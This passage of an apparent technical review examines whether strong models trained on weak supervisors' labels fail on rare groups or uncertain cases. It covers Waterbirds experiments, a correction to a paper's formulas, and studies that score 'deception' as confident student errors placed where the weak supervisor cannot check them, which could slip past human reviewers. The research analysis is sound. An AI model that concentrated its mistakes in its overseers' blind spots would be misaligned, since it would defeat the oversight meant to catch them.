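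Each named failure is still measured as an average. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples each, and a jailbreak score could rise while the model became easier to fool in one language or on one subject. Chen and colleagues also chose problems on which the untrained model had room to improve, and excluded a model from a problem if it already scored 90% or more on any of the benchmarks. This suits a study of how well agents fix failures, but a search for subgroups that got worse would also need to include behaviour that is already good, because that behaviour has more room to get worse than to improve.

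Some failures have no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can't measure alignment directly and must rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, so misjudging what the results imply can produce systematic errors that nobody detects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot work on a failure that is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. They suggest training a model to predict such failures from those of earlier models, and developing ways to estimate the probability of very rare ones. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a full benchmark, but someone would first have to notice those examples.

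## Weak-to-strong training when one group is rare

Each of the two Anthropic studies either trained on weak labels or scored different kinds of failure separately, but neither did both. Liu and colleagues did both in a 2026 paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained strong image models on labels from weaker ones, using data where some groups were rare, and measured worst-group accuracy as well as average accuracy.

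### Spurious correlations and Waterbirds

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a class that helps prediction in the training data but has nothing to do with what defines the class. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) gives the example of collars, which dogs often wear and cats usually don't. A classifier that relies on collars will do well on most pets but badly on cats with collars and dogs without them.

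Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying this problem. Its images show waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds, and the task is to identify the type of bird. The training set has 4,795 images:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. A classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on similar data but wrong on every image in the two mismatched groups. The background is a shortcut, like the chest drain in the X-ray studies. In their theory, Liu and colleagues treat the mismatched images as a single rare group.

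### Two shares of the rare group

Rare examples enter weak-to-strong training twice. The supervisor first learns from a small set of correct labels, where the rare group's share is ℓ. It then labels a larger set for the student, where the rare group's share is u. Developers often can't change ℓ because they receive the supervisor already trained, but they can change u by choosing which unlabelled data to collect.

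Liu and colleagues analyse a task where the models predict a number. The correct number depends on many core features, such as the shape of a bird, and follows the same rule in both groups. A few other features indicate the group. Either model could learn the rule perfectly from enough correct labels, so the supervisor makes mistakes only because its labels are noisy and limited in number. The supervisor also has a more complicated representation of the group than the student does, so it has more to estimate from the same data.

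Let t be the rare group's share of the test data. The two main theorems give the average squared error, leaving out noise that no model could predict:

supervisor's error = c × (k + (t − ℓ)² × |a|²)

student's error = c × (m + |(u − ℓ)a + (t − u)b|² + e)

Here c is the noise in the correct labels times the number of core features, divided by the number of labelled examples. The number k is one more than the number of group features the supervisor uses, so it is at least 2. The vector a measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's representation, relative to the spread within each group. The vector b measures how much of the student's separation between the groups overlaps with the supervisor's. The number m rises from 1 as the two models' group features become more alike. The last term, e, shrinks towards zero as the unlabelled set grows. The formulas hold in the limit where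 the numbers of core features and examples grow in fixed proportion.

In the simplest case, the two models represent the group in unrelated ways, so b is zero and m is 1. If the shares also match, only c × (1 + e) remains. With enough unlabelled data, the student's error is then at most half the supervisor's, because the student can't reproduce the part of the supervisor's error that depends on its group features. If the shares differ, the term (u − ℓ)² × |a|² remains however many weak labels the student sees. More weak labels help the student estimate the supervisor's answers more precisely, but they contain no new information about the truth.

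Liu and colleagues give an example of failure in which ℓ = 0.4, u = 0.1 and the test set is split evenly between the groups. The supervisor's error is c × (k + 0.01|a|²) and the student's is c × (1 + 0.09|a|²), so the student does worse once |a|² exceeds 12.5 × (k − 1). If k is 2, this happens when the group centres are more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart.

### A mistake in the formulas

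This example depends on a mathematical mistake. The error on a mixed test set is the average of the errors on the two groups, weighted by their shares, so it must be linear in t. In both theorems it is quadratic in t. If ℓ is 0.5, for instance, the first formula gives an error of c × (k + 0.25|a|²) on each group but only c × k on an even mix of the two, which is impossible because an average can't be lower than both of the values being averaged.

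The mistake comes from a step in the appendix that calculates the average square of the group features. If a tenth of the examples have the value 3 and the rest have 0, the average of the squares is 0.9, but the square of the average is 0.09. Liu and colleagues use the second quantity where they need the first, and the ICLR version contains the same mistake. Their formulas would be right for a single cluster of examples whose centre moves as the rare group's share changes. Their simulations agree with the formulas, so the simulated data may have had this form. The mistake also affects their formula for the difference in error between the two groups.

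Correcting this step is easy for a student whose features carry no information about the group. With unlimited weak labels, the errors become

supervisor's error = c × (k + (t − ℓ)(1 − 2ℓ) × r)

student's error = c × (1 + (u − ℓ)² × r)

where r = |a|² ÷ (1 + ℓ(1 − ℓ)|a|²). However far apart the groups are, r stays below 1 ÷ (ℓ(1 − ℓ)), which is about 4.2 when ℓ is 0.4. In the example, the student's error is therefore less than 1.4c and the supervisor's is at least 2c, so the failure disappears. On an evenly split test set, this student beats its supervisor for every combination of ℓ and u up to one half. A student that can partly tell the groups apart might still fail. The advice to match the shares survives the correction, since the student's error is lowest when u equals ℓ.

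The corrected formulas can also be used to calculate the error for each group. Suppose k is 2, the groups are very far apart, and each has plenty of correct labels. The supervisor then in effect learns a separate rule for each group, and its rule for the rare group is noisier because it is learned from fewer labels. The student can't tell the groups apart, so it learns a blend of the two rules, weighted by the groups' shares of the unlabelled data. The table gives errors as multiples of c.

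| ℓ | u | Supervisor, common group | Supervisor, rare group | Supervisor, even mix | Student, either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 2.08 | 1.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 20.0 | 10.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 20.0 | 10.5 | 5.26 |

In the last row, the average error on an even mix falls by half, but the error on the common group rises fivefold. The average hides this loss because the rare group improves. Balancing the unlabelled data gave too much weight to the supervisor's worst rule. On test data with the rare group's original 5% share, the student's overall error would also be higher, at 5.26 compared with 2.0.

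The student in that row has equal error on both groups, so it would pass a fairness test that measured only the difference between them. The theory also assumes that the supervisor makes only random errors, which leaves out important systematic ones, such as those made by a supervisor that has learned to identify birds by their backgrounds.

### Four image datasets

The experiments don't depend on the formulas. Liu and colleagues used five pretrained image models of different designs and paired them in every possible way, which gave ten combinations of supervisor and student. In each model they trained only the final layer. They used Waterbirds and three other datasets:

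- BFFHQ, a set of faces in which most of the women are young and most of the men are old
- BG-COCO, which they made themselves by placing cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors
- ImageNet-9, where the background usually matches the object

The experiments used supervisors trained on either balanced data or data with the dataset's original imbalance. They varied the rare group's share of the unlabelled data while keeping the total amount of unlabelled data the same. All the test sets were balanced. The Waterbirds test set, for example, has 451 images from each of the four groups, so the two rare groups make up half of the average score.

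When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, adding rare examples to the unlabelled set generally increased the student's gain over the supervisor. When the supervisor was trained on imbalanced data, the student outperformed it on average across the pairs if the unlabelled data had the same imbalance, but balancing the unlabelled data usually reduced the gain. The table gives the number of pairs, out of ten, that followed each pattern as the share of rare examples rose.

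| Dataset | Original rare share | Balanced supervisor: average gain rose | Balanced supervisor: worst-group gain rose | Biased supervisor: average gain fell | Biased supervisor: worst-group gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 | – | 9 | – |

ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

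The harm from balancing contradicts the usual advice. *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, by LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, describes balancing the groups as the best way to raise worst-group accuracy in ordinary training, although it requires expensive group labels. But in ordinary training the extra rare examples are labeled correctly, while here they are labeled by a supervisor that has seen few such examples. If the supervisor labels most waterbirds on land as "landbirds", adding more of these images teaches the student to rely on the background instead of the bird. A safety team could have the same problem if it collected thousands of examples of a rare kind of dangerous request and had them labeled by a supervisor that had seen only a handful.

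Liu and colleagues don't identify any setting in which the student beat its supervisor on average but had lower worst-group accuracy. The nearest evidence compares students of the same supervisor with each other, rather than with the supervisor. On BFFHQ with a balanced supervisor, adding rare examples raised average accuracy for all ten pairs but didn't raise worst-group accuracy for one of them. On Waterbirds with a biased supervisor, worst-group accuracy fell for eight pairs and average accuracy for only seven, so in at least one pair worst-group accuracy fell while average accuracy did not. In both cases, a developer choosing between two unlabelled sets by average accuracy could have missed the effect on the worst group.

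Worst-group accuracy can also fail to show that a group got worse, because it can rise while accuracy on an easier group falls, as in the last row of the theoretical example. The paper doesn't report separate accuracies for all four groups, so its results could include such losses. If the strong model's worst-group accuracy is below the supervisor's, though, the strong model must do worse on at least one group, because the supervisor scored at least its own minimum on every group.

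### Retraining on confident examples

To increase the gain when the shares differ, Liu and colleagues add a second round of training. After the student has learned from the weak labels, their method ranks the unlabelled examples by the student's confidence, keeps the most confident fraction, and retrains the student on the supervisor's labels for those examples. It needs no group labels for this. The second round also uses a different training objective, called generalized cross-entropy:

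loss = (1 − pᵠ) ÷ q

Here p is the probability the student gives to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes a student that confidently rejects a label. Under cross-entropy, the loss is 6.6 times as large when p is 1% as when p is 50%. With q at 0.7, it is only 2.5 times as large, so training on a wrong label does less to change a confident, correct prediction.

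Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons with ordinary weak-to-strong training. The three exceptions all had a biased supervisor and balanced unlabelled data. The table gives the mean improvements as percentages of the ordinary student's accuracy.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, imbalanced unlabelled data: average | Same setting: worst group | Biased supervisor, balanced unlabelled data: average | Same setting: worst group |
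|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

Across both settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 21% in relative terms, which would be a rise from 50% to about 61%. These figures compare the retrained student with the ordinary student, so they don't show whether the retrained student beat its supervisor. The worst-group results are also means over many pairs, some of which may have lost accuracy. On Waterbirds, the method improved both average and worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by more than OpenAI's confidence loss did.

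With a biased supervisor and balanced unlabelled data, the student's most confident examples came almost entirely from the common group, and nearly all had correct weak labels. Retraining on these examples therefore discards much of the rare group. Liu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it brings the rare group's share closer to its share in the supervisor's training data. A further test on Waterbirds supports them. Retraining on all the examples instead of the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by only 2.4.

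Discarding rare examples is safe only if the student can learn what it needs from the common ones. A waterbird has the same shape on land as on water, so a student with good pretrained features can learn the shape from images with a water background. But a dangerous request in an unfamiliar code may have nothing in common with ordinary requests, so the student might have been able to learn about it only from the discarded examples. Other methods seek out rare examples instead of discarding them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes one that looks for minority groups among the examples with the highest loss. With weak labels, though, an example may have a high loss only because its label is wrong.

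Liu and colleagues plot the student's confidence separately for common and rare examples, and again by whether the supervisor and student were right. One category in the second split is "weak correct, strong wrong", but they don't break it down by group, so the plots don't show directly which group the student's new mistakes fall in.

The method also has two settings to choose, the fraction of examples to keep and q. Liu and colleagues searched over several values of each and set aside a fifth of the balanced test data for validation when they needed it. A developer without trusted labels would have no such set, and a validation set with the original imbalance could be misleading. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), classifiers tuned for average validation accuracy did consistently badly on minority groups in the validation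 and test data. They often classified those groups perfectly in the training data because they had memorized the examples.

### Fairness and robustness in language models

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, studied whether a language model can become fairer or more robust than its weak supervisor. Their main experiments used two models from the Pythia family, with 14 million parameters for the supervisor and 410 million for the student. They tested four properties:

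- Fairness, on the Adult income data. They measured the difference between the shares of men and women that the model predicted to have high incomes.
- Robustness to unfamiliar style, on film-review sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English.
- Robustness to attack, on text that an adversary had altered slightly to cause mistakes.
- Privacy, on emails from the company Enron. They gave the model the start of a passage from its training data and measured how much of the rest it reproduced.

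They trained each pair in three ways: without safeguards, with a safeguard for the supervisor only, and with safeguards for both models. The fairness safeguard penalizes predictions that vary with sex, and the robustness safeguards train the model on altered text. A "yes" in the table means the student did better than its supervisor and the ceiling model did better than the student.

| Safeguards | Fairness | Unfamiliar style | Attacks | Privacy |
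|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Without safeguards, the student's predictions differed between men and women about as much as its supervisor's did. With safeguards for both models, this difference fell by up to 60%, while accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%. A smaller difference in predictions doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy for women, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared how often the model correctly identified men and women with high incomes.

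Adding safeguards only to the supervisor raised its accuracy on attacked text from 71% to 78%. The student also improved but did not surpass it. On text in unfamiliar styles, the student did surpass the supervisor, with 75% accuracy compared with 72%. When Pawelczyk and colleagues used a larger supervisor, with 70 million parameters, the student no longer surpassed it on attacked text, even with safeguards for both models.

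The student clearly did worse than its supervisor only on privacy. Without safeguards, the supervisor correctly reproduced 18% of the rest of a passage, and the student reproduced 45%. With safeguards on both models, the rates fell to 14% and 26%. Larger models memorize more of their training data, and the ceiling model was no more private than the supervisor, so weak labels are probably not the main cause.

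The fairness results concern a group that Pawelczyk and colleagues chose in advance. Their penalty also requires every training example to include the person's sex, so it could not have protected a group whose membership nobody had recorded.

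## Confident errors on harmlessness data where the weak supervisor is unsure

The cases where the weak supervisor is unsure can also form a slice. Its labels are least reliable there, so they do little to correct a student that becomes confidently wrong. Two studies looked for such errors in language models that judge which of two replies is less harmful. Both trained a strong model on a weaker one's labels, as OpenAI did in 2023, and both call the errors they counted "deception". Neither compares the student's accuracy on the slice with the supervisor's.

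### Adding a goal that conflicts with harmlessness

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied students that learn harmlessness from a weak supervisor while a second goal conflicts with it. The conflict is bound to cause some mistakes, and they worried that these would occur in cases the student could have judged correctly but the supervisor could not check. They used CAI-Harmless, a dataset of paired replies to users' requests, with 4,000 correctly labelled pairs for training the supervisor, 4,000 for the supervisor to label, and 4,000 for testing.

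The supervisor and a ceiling model were both trained on correct labels to determine which test pairs each one "knows", meaning that it gives the right answer a probability of at least 75%. The region of interest contains the pairs that the ceiling model knows and the supervisor doesn't. These include pairs where the supervisor is unsure and pairs where it is confidently wrong, such as when it gives the right answer a probability of only 5%.

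Yang and colleagues then trained students in three ways:

- With no conflict, the student learned only from the supervisor's labels.
- With explicit conflict, training also rewarded the student for choosing the harmful reply whenever it already favoured that reply.
- With implicit conflict, the student also learned from 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons of helpfulness. Helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness when a user asks for something dangerous.

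They call a pair's loss a "conflict tax" if the student without a conflict got it right and the student with one got it wrong. The deception score is the share of these new errors that fall in the region:

deception score = new errors in the region ÷ all new errors

One of the paper's examples is a request for ways to steal electricity, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Mistral-7B as the student. The supervisor gave the safer reply a probability of 43%, and the ceiling model gave it 99%. The student trained without a conflict gave it 53%, and helpfulness data lowered this to 30%. The pair therefore adds to the deception score. But the supervisor also favoured the harmful reply, so the student made the same error as its supervisor, and the student trained without a conflict had only just been right.

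### Higher scores with larger capability gaps

The first experiments used reward models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, with up to 6.7 billion parameters. All the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. Scores rose with the student's capability and fell with the supervisor's.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with SimPO and DPO, which train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The pattern also held when they moved the threshold for counting a pair as known to 70%, 80% or 85%, and when they used Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Weakening the explicit conflict lowered the scores.

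The reward-model students were usually more accurate than their supervisors, in some cases even with a conflicting goal. Under SimPO, however, students of the two smallest GPT-2 models did worse than their supervisors over the whole test set, and better supervisors did not consistently produce gains. In those cases the average did not rise, so it could not have hidden a loss.

Training only on correct labels that the supervisor was confident about barely lowered the scores, if at all. Giving less weight to its unsure labels didn't help much either. It worked better to have the weak model supervise a mid-sized one, which then labelled data for Mistral-7B. This lowered the deception score and raised accuracy, although a substantial share of new errors still fell in the region. Yang and colleagues defined the region by the original supervisor and Mistral-7B throughout, so a change in its size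 can't explain the improvement.

### The region grows with the gap

Region size is a more serious problem when comparing students of different capability. A stronger ceiling model knows more pairs, and a weaker supervisor knows fewer, so a larger capability gap usually means a larger region. If new errors were spread evenly, a larger region would contain more of them. The score can be rewritten as

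deception score = region's share of correct answers × (loss rate in region ÷ overall loss rate)

where the correct answers are those of the student without a conflict, and the loss rate is the share of them that the conflict turns into errors. In this invented example, both students start with 3,000 correct answers.

| | Weaker student | Stronger student |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the region | 600 | 1,200 |
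| Loss rate, everywhere | 10% | 5% |
| New errors in total | 300 | 150 |
| New errors in the region | 60 | 60 |
| Deception score | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The stronger student has twice the score, although it lost half as large a share of its correct answers in the region.

Yang and colleagues recognized this problem and compared the growth of the score with that of the region, using GPT-2-XL as the supervisor. The score grew faster, especially with explicit conflict, and they concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. This control is only partial because it covers one supervisor and measures the region as a share of all test pairs instead of the pairs that the student had right. A stronger student probably starts with more correct answers in the region, so more of them can become wrong. They also ran each experiment only once, so they could not tell how many borderline answers,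 like the 53% in the electricity example, would have changed between two runs with the same goal.

### Why a high score does not show intent

Yang and colleagues suggest that a student may perceive what its supervisor doesn't know and choose to make its mistakes there. The explicit-conflict objective would produce much the same pattern without any such perception. For a reward model, it is

loss = cross-entropy to the supervisor's probability + α × cross-entropy to the wrong answer

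where the second term applies only while the student favours the wrong answer. Suppose the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of w. While the second term is active, the loss is lowest when the student gives the right answer w ÷ (1 + α). The main experiments set α to 0.5, which makes this two-thirds of w, and two-thirds of w is below 50% whenever w is below 75%.

A student that reaches a wrong answer therefore tends to keep it if the supervisor gave the right answer a probability below 75%, and to correct it otherwise. Pairs below that same threshold count as unknown to the supervisor. Real training is more complicated, since every pair affects the same parameters and the researchers made only one pass through the data. But the objective itself favours new errors on pairs unknown to the supervisor, and a stronger student's ceiling model will know more of those pairs.

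Implicit conflict has no such exact threshold, but a similar explanation is plausible. The helpfulness labels were all correct, while the harmlessness labels were least reliable on examples where the weak supervisor was unsure or wrong. On those examples, the harmlessness labels would counteract the helpfulness data least.

Yang and colleagues also looked for "spontaneous" deception by comparing the student without a conflict with the ceiling model. Many errors again fell in the region. They acknowledge that the supervisor's wrong labels could explain this, since a stronger student's region contains a larger share of those labels.

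### Four training pipelines and two datasets

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, requiring the student to be confident and the supervisor unsure. They used Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3.1 with eight billion as the student. Both models had already been trained as assistants.

The supervisor learned from human preferences, either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate the preferred replies, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The student then learned from the supervisor's labels, either by SFT or by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The four resulting pipelines were tested on two collections of human preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmless part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Each collection supplied 5,000 pairs for training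 the supervisor, 5,000 for training the student and 5,000 for testing.

A model's confidence depends on how likely it would be to write each reply. If it would be equally likely to write either, its confidence in the safer one is 50%. The blind-spot score is

blind-spot score = student errors with student below 25% and supervisor between 25% and 75% ÷ all student errors

where both percentages are confidence in the safer reply. The table gives the results, with an added column that converts each score into a share of all test pairs.

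| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Student's error rate | Variance of student's confidence | Blind-spot score | Blind-spot errors, share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 49.9% | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 50.3% | 0.016 | 0.019 | 1.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → SFT | 50.0% | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 46.8% | 0.088 | 0.457 | 21.4% |
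| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 49.8% | 0.025 | 0.023 | 1.1% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 56.0% | 0.041 | 0.162 | 9.1% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → SFT | 50.0% | 0.025 | 0.040 | 2.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 54.4% | 0.050 | 0.073 | 4.0% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the blind-spot score ranges from 0.002 to 0.457. The student with the highest score made the fewest errors, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

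All eight students scored close to chance, and two were clearly below it. These are poor examples of weak-to-strong generalization, and Osooli and colleagues don't report the supervisors' accuracy for comparison. The blind-spot measure may partly explain the results. A model can assign high probability to the wording of a harmful reply and still classify the reply as harmful when prompted. The researchers produced the training labels by prompting the supervisors to choose between the two replies, so a supervisor that is "unsure" by this measure may have been quite confident in its label.

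### Confidence spread as a warning sign

Osooli and colleagues looked for a warning sign of a high blind-spot score. The best was the variance of the student's confidence, which is high when the student often gives probabilities far from 50%. Its rank correlation with the score was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the eight settings had the same order on both measures. The correlation was 0.89 without the most extreme setting.

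Eight settings is a small sample, and they are not independent because they share two datasets and each supervisor trained two of the students. Osooli and colleagues call the result exploratory. The correlation also follows partly from the definitions, because a student whose confidence always stays near 50% can't make a confident error and so must score close to zero.

The supervisor's uncertainty seems to contribute little to the correlation. When Osooli and colleagues also counted the student's confident errors where the supervisor was confidently wrong, the correlation with variance rose to 1. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisors' confidence had a standard deviation of about 0.12 to 0.13. If it was centred near 50%, the "blind spot" between 25% and 75% contained at least 73% of the pairs, and about 95% if the distribution was bell-shaped.

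A supplementary table in the paper gives the standard deviation of each student's confidence, but it appears to list the students of each dataset in reverse order by mistake. As printed, the student with the score of 0.457 has a standard deviation of 0.117, which is too small for a fifth of its answers to be confident errors. Reversing the order makes the standard deviations closely match the variances in the main table.

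A student's confidence spread is attractive as a warning sign because developers can calculate it without trusted labels, but confidence also spreads out when a student learns to answer correctly. For students that are right about half the time, more confident answers mean more confident errors, but a student that is right 95% of the time could have an even wider spread and few errors of any kind. Osooli and colleagues did not test whether stopping training early or choosing a student with lower variance in confidence would reduce the errors.

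### The reversal on HH-RLHF

The highest-scoring student on each dataset was trained by RLAIF, but the two had different supervisors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the RLHF supervisor's student scored 0.457 and the SFT supervisor's scored 0.019. On HH-RLHF, the SFT supervisor's student scored higher, at 0.162 compared with 0.073, even though the RLHF supervisor's student had the higher variance. Osooli and colleagues infer that the supervisor's training affects where its blind spots are.

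A broader count helps explain the reversal. On HH-RLHF, the student and the RLHF supervisor were both confidently wrong on 22.7% of the student's errors, compared with 7.6% for the student and the SFT supervisor. The student trained by the RLHF supervisor may therefore have inherited more of its confident mistakes.

The size of the unsure band may account for a small part of the difference. On the HH-RLHF pairs used to train the student, the variance of the supervisor's confidence was 0.050 after RLHF and 0.027 after SFT. If both distributions were bell-shaped around 50%, the band would contain about 74% of pairs after RLHF and 87% after SFT. The scores differ by much more than this, over twofold.

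### Noise in human judgements of harm

Both studies depend on correctly identifying which reply is less harmful, but the human labels that Osooli and colleagues treat as the truth are often doubtful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on HH-RLHF, reports that its researchers agreed with the paid raters only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If both groups were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 75% of the time. Anthropic let the raters use their own intuitions about what counts as harmful.

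A reply labelled less harmful may still be harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 replies that HH-RLHF's raters had preferred as more harmless. They judged 43.7% harmful and 11.8% acceptable, and in the rest the model had failed to give a useful answer. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies marked as safer in PKU-SafeRLHF, and it rated 82.2% of them unsafe. These labels aren't necessarily wrong, since they only rank two replies. But preferring the worse of two harmful replies is much less serious than preferring dangerous instructions to a refusal, and both deception scores count the two errors equally.

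Some labels are plainly wrong, though. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an automated check that compared the 8,500 most suspicious comparisons in HH-RLHF's training data with similar ones and found 3,873 flawed records. In some of these, raters had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Raters also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in another dataset, PluriHarms, the median rater gave conflicting scores to about a third of the similar prompts they had rated.

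The PKU-SafeRLHF team had met this problem in an earlier dataset. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that disagreements about harmlessness in the first two weeks made a large portion of the rankings unusable. Some of these disagreements were about how an assistant should discuss topics such as gun control. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) combined human and AI judgements to make the labels more consistent, but still found that annotators differed over categories of harm.

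Random label errors make real differences look smaller. If a share n of the test labels is wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = 50% + (1 − 2n) × (true accuracy − 50%)

Suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of a slice and its student on 50%. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, their measured accuracies would be 55% and 50%, so the gap would look half as large as it is. Systematic errors can reverse the comparison. A supervisor that learned from the same raters may share their mistakes, and a student that corrects those mistakes would then appear less accurate than the supervisor. This is most likely on ambiguous pairs, where the supervisor may also be unsure.

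### Error rates in the region

A subgroup's share of errors can rise when errors elsewhere fall, so neither score shows whether performance on the subgroup got worse. Showing that would require error rates on a fixed set of pairs, for the supervisor and for the student before and after training.

Yang and colleagues' definition uses the correct answers to sort the pairs, which biases a comparison between the student and the supervisor. In an invented test set of 4,000 pairs, the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of at least 75% on 1,600 pairs, between 50% and 75% on 1,000, and below 50% on 1,400. Its accuracy is 65% overall but only 42% on the 2,400 pairs that it "doesn't know", because that group includes all its mistakes and none of its confident correct answers. A student that guessed at random would score about 50% on that group and so seem to improve on the supervisor.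 On the other 1,600 pairs, the supervisor is right every time by definition, so the student could only match it or do worse.

Osooli and colleagues' 25% to 75% band avoids this bias because it depends only on how unsure the supervisor is. They report the number of confident student errors in the band, but not the number of test pairs there or either model's total errors. With those numbers, a reader could check whether the student did worse than the supervisor. The accuracy of the original Llama 3.1 on the same pairs would show whether training on the weak labels had made the student worse.

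Confident errors can be dangerous even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a developer sends every case with a confidence between 25% and 75% to a human reviewer. The reviewer would see all of the supervisor's mistakes in that range but would miss the student's confident mistakes. For the student that scored 0.457, these missed mistakes would make up 21.4% of the test pairs.

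## Slice discovery methods and what weak labels do to them

In the studies of confident errors, researchers chose in advance to examine cases where the supervisor was unsure. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that searches for slices nobody has defined. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out that collecting all of a model's mistakes is trivial and reveals nothing beyond the mistakes themselves. The members of a useful slice also have something in common, so developers know what new data to collect.

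Most methods follow a similar recipe:

1. Represent each example as a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar examples have similar numbers. The vector usually comes from an inner layer of a neural network.
2. Add information about how the model did on the example, such as whether its answer was right.
3. Group nearby examples into clusters, and look for clusters with many errors.
4. Describe each cluster, either by having a person inspect it or by matching it to text.

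None of this requires anyone to label the slices. But the second step normally requires the correct answers, which a developer with only weak labels doesn't have.

### GEORGE, Spotlight and Domino

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) designed GEORGE to find and reduce hidden stratification in *No Subclass Left Behind*. They argue that clustering should work because a classifier's answer depends only on its internal representation of the input. If the classifier does worse on one subset of a class than on another, the two subsets must have different distributions of representations, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier they are to separate. The difference may still be too slight for a clustering algorithm to detect, as with the metal hardware in the MURA X-rays.

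GEORGE first trains an ordinary classifier on the class labels. It then takes each example's representation from the classifier's second-to-last layer, reduces it to a few dimensions, and clusters each class separately. Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare subsets with the most errors, so Sohoni and colleagues split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and filtered out the spurious ones.

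The second stage trains a new classifier to minimize

largest average loss in any cluster

instead of the average loss over all the data. If one cluster has a loss of 0.9 and the rest have 0.2, training concentrates on the cluster with 0.9.

On four image tasks, accuracy on the worst cluster estimated accuracy on the worst real subset better than overall accuracy did, reducing the discrepancy by more than half on average. The second stage lowered the error rate on the worst subset by an average of 22% in relative terms, compared with 51% when the same training used real subset labels. GEORGE needs true class labels to train the classifier and separate the classes in the first stage, and to calculate the losses in the second.

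Spotlight (d'Eon et al., 2022) searches a trained model's final-layer representations for dense regions with high loss, rather than dividing all the data into clusters (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., *CB-SLICE*, 2026). A person then has to work out what the examples in each region have in common. Spotlight needs true labels because the loss measures how much probability the model gave to the right answer.

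Domino takes its vectors from CLIP, a separate model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It assumes that each slice has a typical location among these vectors, a typical true label and a typical prediction. For each example, it scores every slice by

slice size × P(vector | slice) × [P(true label | slice) × P(prediction | slice)]ᵞ

where P(vector | slice) is how likely that vector is for a member of the slice, and the other terms work the same way. The setting γ controls how much the label and prediction count relative to the image's appearance. A slice with "fracture" as its typical label and "no fracture" as its typical prediction, for example, is a group of similar-looking missed fractures. Because CLIP also converts text to vectors, Domino can describe a slice with the phrases closest to it.

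These descriptions come from CLIP, not from the model under test, so they may not identify what caused the errors. When Konforti and colleagues used Domino to explain a slice of women's faces that a classifier had misclassified, one of Domino's keywords was "man".

### Newer methods

Konforti and colleagues wanted explanations that come from the model itself. CB-SLICE therefore works only with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "medium size", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It keeps only the examples the model got wrong and identifies the concepts with most influence on those predictions, using the score

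influence = (1 − c) × change if the concept is set to absent + c × change if it is set to present

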